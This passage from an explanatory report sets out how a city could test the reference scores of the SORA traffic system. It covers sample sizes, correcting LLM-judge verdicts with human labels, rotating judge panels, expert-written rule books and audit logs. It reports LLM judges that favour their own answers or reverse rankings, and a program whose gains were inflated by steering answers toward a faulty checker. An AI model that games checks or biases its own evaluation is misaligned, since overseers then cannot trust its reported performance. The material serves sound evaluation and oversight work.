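The city needs 97 independent cases to estimate the reference's average error to within 0.03 when individual errors have a spread of 0.15, since (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 96.04. Halving the margin to 0.015 raises the number of cases to 385.

A spread of 0.15 is realistic for errors that come from the vehicle count. Suppose people count the vehicles by hand and recalculate SORA's reference from their counts. If the detector wrongly reports congestion in 5% of cases, SORA's original reference is 0.70 too high in those cases and correct in the rest. The average error is then 0.035 and the spread is 0.153.

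This test checks only the detector, because a wrong formula would give the same wrong answer even with a perfect count. To check the formula, the city has to compare its results with actual outcomes, which takes far more cases. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, so the differences have a spread of nearly 0.5. A margin of 0.03 therefore requires about 1,070 cases, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 385.

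The cases must also be independent of one another. Ninety-seven frames from one traffic jam are little more than one case. If the city takes five cases a day and errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 212 cases to match the precision of 97 independent ones. Errors can also cancel out in an average. A reference that is 0.15 too high at night and 0.15 too low by day has an average error of zero, so day and night each need their own sample.

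A city that saved money by letting a model label part of the sample would bring back the dependence that the sample was supposed to remove. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

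Human labels are expensive, and model verdicts are cheap but biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. They average the model's predictions over many unlabelled cases, then subtract the model's average error on a small labelled set:

estimate = average prediction on unlabelled cases − average of (prediction − truth) on labelled cases

Suppose a city wants to know what share of 5,000 archived traffic proposals were sound, and a language-model judge passes 80% of them. Traffic officers check another 200 proposals, drawn at random from the same archive. They find 70% of these sound, while the judge passes 82%, so the judge overstates the share by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 68% for the archive.

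The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / labelled cases + variance of its verdicts / unlabelled cases)

The first term usually dominates because there are few labelled cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out this term for pass-or-fail verdicts. The variance of the judge's errors is the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the overstatement. If the judge wrongly passed 32 of the 200 proposals and wrongly failed eight, the variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, and the margin is 6.1 percentage points. The officers' 200 labels alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, so adding 5,000 model verdicts reduces it by only 0.3 points. If the judge had wrongly passed ten and wrongly failed two, the margin would be 3.6 points, about the same as from 635 officer labels alone.

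The reduction in labels therefore depends on the quality of the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction can at most halve the number of labels needed. Larger reductions were also rare in their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench.

The following example comes close to the limit. Suppose a candidate model and its judge are each right 90% of the time, and the judge's only mistake is to fail correct answers. The basic correction then saves no labels, because the judge's errors vary exactly as much as the true results do. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) refines the correction by giving the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. Here the best weight is 0.5, and with unlimited unlabelled cases, 200 labels give the same precision as 360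 would without the judge. This limit will matter most to a city that uses an established model to judge a newer and better one.

Dorner and colleagues also warn that a judge can agree with human labels at a high rate and still be biased. Suppose two candidates have true accuracies of 90% and 88%, and a judge is right about 95% of the answers from each. If it wrongly fails 5% of the first candidate's answers and wrongly passes 5% of the second's, it scores them at 85% and 93%, which reverses their ranking. The officers therefore need to label a separate sample for each candidate.

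The method corrects averages, so the city can use it to find out how often a judge or a reference is wrong, but not whether either is wrong about the road in front of the camera. It also requires the labelled cases to be typical of the rest. If the officers labelled only the proposals that SORA approved, the correction could be very inaccurate for those SORA denied.

### Judges from different families

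Another remedy is to use several judges, so that no single model's habits determine the result. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) divides a judge's score into the average a whole panel would give, an offset for that judge's strictness or leniency, and random variation. Adding test questions reduces the random variation but not the offset. *CyclicJudge* therefore rotates the judges, still using only one per answer, so that each scores an equal share of the answers and the offsets cancel.

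They tested this with five models from different developers, which served as both candidates and judges. Each method had five judge calls for each of MT-Bench's 80 questions. They repeated the comparison on 5,000 random subsamples and checked each ranking against the ranking from all judges and all answers.

| How the judges were assigned | Rank correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
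|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 0.716 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.969 | 27.2% |
| Judges in rotation | 0.980 | 20.0% |

With one judge, the choice of judge determined the winner about half the time. Rotation beats the full panel with the same number of calls because it uses its five calls to score five different answers from the candidate instead of one. On a second benchmark, with 50 simulated mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of runs, while none of the three methods with several judges ever did.

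These figures measure agreement with the panel, and the panel may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Rotation also reduces self-preference without eliminating it when a candidate sits on its own panel. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers the joint highest score, while each of the other four judges ranked them last, and under rotation it would still cast a fifth of the votes on its own answers. A panel that contains none of the candidates avoids this problem.

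Judges from different vendors may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often than models from different companies. Developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on one another's models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is built on a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a city that paired it with a Qwen judge would be using closely related models from two vendors. Even unrelated models would make the same mistake about a road if they all received the same wrong vehicle count.

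Changing the judge's evidence as well as its developer is safer. The program in *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for long AI-written reports by creating the answer key from source documents. A language model summarises each document and writes one to six questions with answers that the document supports. The program then merges duplicates, removes implausible answers and keeps the 20 most important questions on each topic. A report scores well if it answers many of them.

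Li and colleagues tested the method against a known weakness of such evaluations, in which a system scores well because it and the evaluator rely on the same model or similar prompts. They found that grounding the evaluation in documents and using models from different families (Claude and Llama) together protected against this. Their rankings of the AI systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written questions and 0.505 with rankings from fully manual evaluation. If there were no ties, about 87% and 75% of pairs of systems, respectively, were in the same order.

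The program's questions are a fairly good substitute for human ones, but full human evaluation orders about a quarter of the pairs differently. For a city, grounding would mean taking reference answers from incident reports or maintenance records instead of a model's general knowledge. The reference would be only as good as those records and the procedure that selects them.

### Standards written by people

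Experts can also write the standard themselves. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google Cloud, describes a system that monitors business agents, such as one that processes invoices. The system relies on a rule book in ordinary language that lists every check, threshold and permitted decision. Experts can read and edit the rule book without knowing any code.

After the agent makes a decision, a second component checks the decision against the rule book, partly with ordinary code and partly with a language model. This component needs no answer key, so it also works on new cases. If the language model finds a violation, the system repeats the check twice and reports the violation only if all three runs agree.

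Requiring all three runs to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed violations. If each run had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, all three would raise one together only 0.1% of the time. But if each run had an independent 80% chance of detecting a real violation, the system would report only 51% of violations. The system also labels a decision "fully compliant" at a compliance score of 80%, which seems lenient for decisions about payments and would be reckless for decisions about fires.

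This system handles corrections differently from SORA, whose corrections change the answer before anyone records it. An expert describes an error in plain language, and the system turns the description into a rule with an exact condition and a remedy. It tests the rule on other cases, and the expert then approves or rejects it. An approved rule corrects later outputs without changing the agent, and the log keeps the original output next to the corrected version, so an auditor can see what the agent would have done by itself.

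Rules written by people reduce the dependence on a model's interpretation of the policy. But they take expert time to write, and they don't show whether following the policy prevents jams. The independence is also easy to lose. Omran and colleagues wrote their current rule book by hand, but they plan a tool that would derive one from the agent's own code and sample outputs. If the code contained a mistake, the tool could turn it into a rule, and the agent would then comply with that rule perfectly. A rule book drafted this way could still save time if experts checked it against the original policy.

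### Checking the checker

Any judge or checker needs to be tested against an outside standard. Samani and Atkeson recommend comparing samples of an evaluator's verdicts with a reference, such as human labels, and adjusting how much to rely on the evaluator based on the result. They cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks and a program determined which plans worked. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

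With these numbers, GPT-4's approval raised the probability that a plan was valid from 55% to only 59%. An operator who looked only at valid plans would have found the judge right 98% of the time. Spot checks should therefore report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges, but the calculation is the same for any judge.

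Samani and Atkeson also advise recording each model output before any other component acts on it. In the same study, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid, and 88 were valid after repeated corrections by the program, so only the first figure measures GPT-4's planning alone. *SORA-ATMAS* reports the models' errors at iteration 0, before any feedback, but doesn't specify whether the scores in later iterations are the models' own outputs or include an adjustment by code. A separate record of the raw outputs would show which.

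Even a simple mechanical checker can be wrong often enough to change a result. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, built a program that reads a user's explicit requests, such as a length limit, checks whether a language model's answer meets them, and asks for a rewrite if it doesn't. When he examined the checker, he found that over half of its "violated" verdicts were wrong for requests that required it to analyse the structure of the answer. He corrected the checker, froze it and scored the same answers again. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 329 prompts:

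| Measurement | Answers that met every request, model alone | With the program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 186 | 267 | 81 |
| Corrected checker, same answers | 209 | 263 | 54 |
| Corrected checker, new answers after a repair to the program | 209 | 284 | 75 |

A third of the original gain disappeared because the corrected checker no longer counted punctuation towards an answer's length, while the part of the program that controlled length still did. The program had been steering answers towards the checker's old way of counting, which is a small example of a shared error. After Yuan made both count length the same way and generated new answers, most of the gain returned.

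He also labelled answers to 20 prompts to calibrate two AI annotators. He judged none of the answers acceptable for seven of these prompts. One annotator agreed on two of the seven and the other on five. This comparison was useful, but the only human judge had built the system. The checker also still depends on the step that reads the requests. That step found nothing to check in 25 prompts, and the results count all of them as successes.

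SORA's operators could rescore past rounds in the same way. If they keep the raw inputs and the models' original outputs, they can correct the reference later and recalculate the winner of each round.

### What the blockchain log proves

SORA's logs would contain much of the material for such a recalculation. According to *SORA-ATMAS*, the domain agents sign the models' scores and record them on one blockchain. SORA records its decisions on a second blockchain, along with the selected model, the feedback and the version of the policy. An auditor could recover the reference for a past round by adding a losing model's error (positive or negative) to its score.

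The log can show what SORA decided, in what order and under which policy, and that nobody has changed the entries since. The protection against changes depends on who controls the computers that validate new entries. Antuley and colleagues use a private blockchain with a fixed set of validators. If one city department controlled all of them, it could replace the record, so some validators should belong to an outside body such as an audit office.

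Readers can't verify from the log that an entry was true when SORA wrote it. A log of 10,000 decisions could be complete even if the reference was wrong every time.

The log could still help to test the reference. If SORA logs each forecast before the hour begins, nobody can adjust it after the outcome is known. The same applies to the scoring rules and the list of test cases. For this test, an evaluator needs to prove the order and timing of the entries.

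### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

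Annex III includes AI that dispatches emergency services, which would cover SORA's fire domain. It also includes safety components in road traffic management. A system that diverts cars to keep ambulance routes open might count as a safety component, while one that only shortens journeys might not. The Act would not normally apply to a deployment in Karachi or Islamabad unless the system's output was used in the EU.

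The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the paragraph covers a system whose model weights never change. The stronger argument is that it does, because the Act regulates the whole AI system, including the stored corrections and the trust record. These change how SORA responds to the same road, and its outputs become inputs for later rounds, which is the risk the paragraph describes. A developer could still argue that SORA's language models learn nothing, because they return to their original behaviour once the operator deletes the corrections. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a cautious city would assume the paragraph applies.

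The answer matters less than it might seem, because Article 15 also requires every high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, whether or not it learns. But the article doesn't require developers to use an independent reference, so a city would have to include one in its own evaluation.

### A protocol for the traffic case

A city that wanted to test SORA's traffic reference could proceed in this order:

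1. **Define the event.** Officials choose one that can be checked, such as an average speed below 15 kilometres per hour within the next hour. Bus positions or roadside speed sensors record the outcome, so the result doesn't depend on the camera that supplies the vehicle count.
2. **Fix the rules in advance.** They write down the scoring method, the grounds for excluding a case and the result that the reference has to achieve, and log all of this before collecting any data.
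3. **Run a trial without consequences.** For 800 one-hour periods, spread over several roads and at least two months, SORA and the three models log their scores before each hour begins. The prompts ask the models for the probability of the event and contain no corrections. The city manages traffic as usual and reports separately any hour in which it diverted cars.
4. **Check the camera.** People count the vehicles in 97 daytime and 97 night-time cases without seeing the detector's count, and someone recalculates the reference from their figures. At five minutes a case, this takes about 16 hours. If the average error exceeds 0.05 in either group, the city repairs the detector and repeats the trial.
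5. **Turn the reference into a forecast.** The first 400 periods show how often a jam follows each reference value. If jams follow 55% of the cases with a reference of 0.85, the forecast for such cases becomes 0.55.
6. **Score everyone on the other 400 periods.** The city calculates the Brier score of the converted reference, of each model, and of a simple forecast that uses the usual frequency of jams at that hour. If the reference can't beat the simple forecast, SORA should not use it to score models. If one of the models clearly beats the reference, the city should use that model's forecasts and leave the corrections off.
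7. **Test the corrections.** If the reference passes, the models answer new cases with and without corrections in the prompt. The city turns the feedback on only if it improves their Brier scores against real outcomes.
8. **Check any judge of the explanations.** If a language model grades the written explanations, the city uses a rotating panel without the three candidates. Officers label 200 explanations from each candidate, and the city uses these labels to correct the judges' pass rates.
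9. **Keep checking.** Each month, people count the vehicles in 30 randomly chosen cases, including some in which SORA denied the proposal. This is enough to estimate the detector's effect on the reference to within about 0.05. The city also scores that month's forecasts against the recorded outcomes, and repeats steps 3 to 7 whenever a provider changes a model.

If a monthly check fails, SORA stops sending corrections. The operators then delete those already in the prompts and restore the trust record to its state at the last check that passed.
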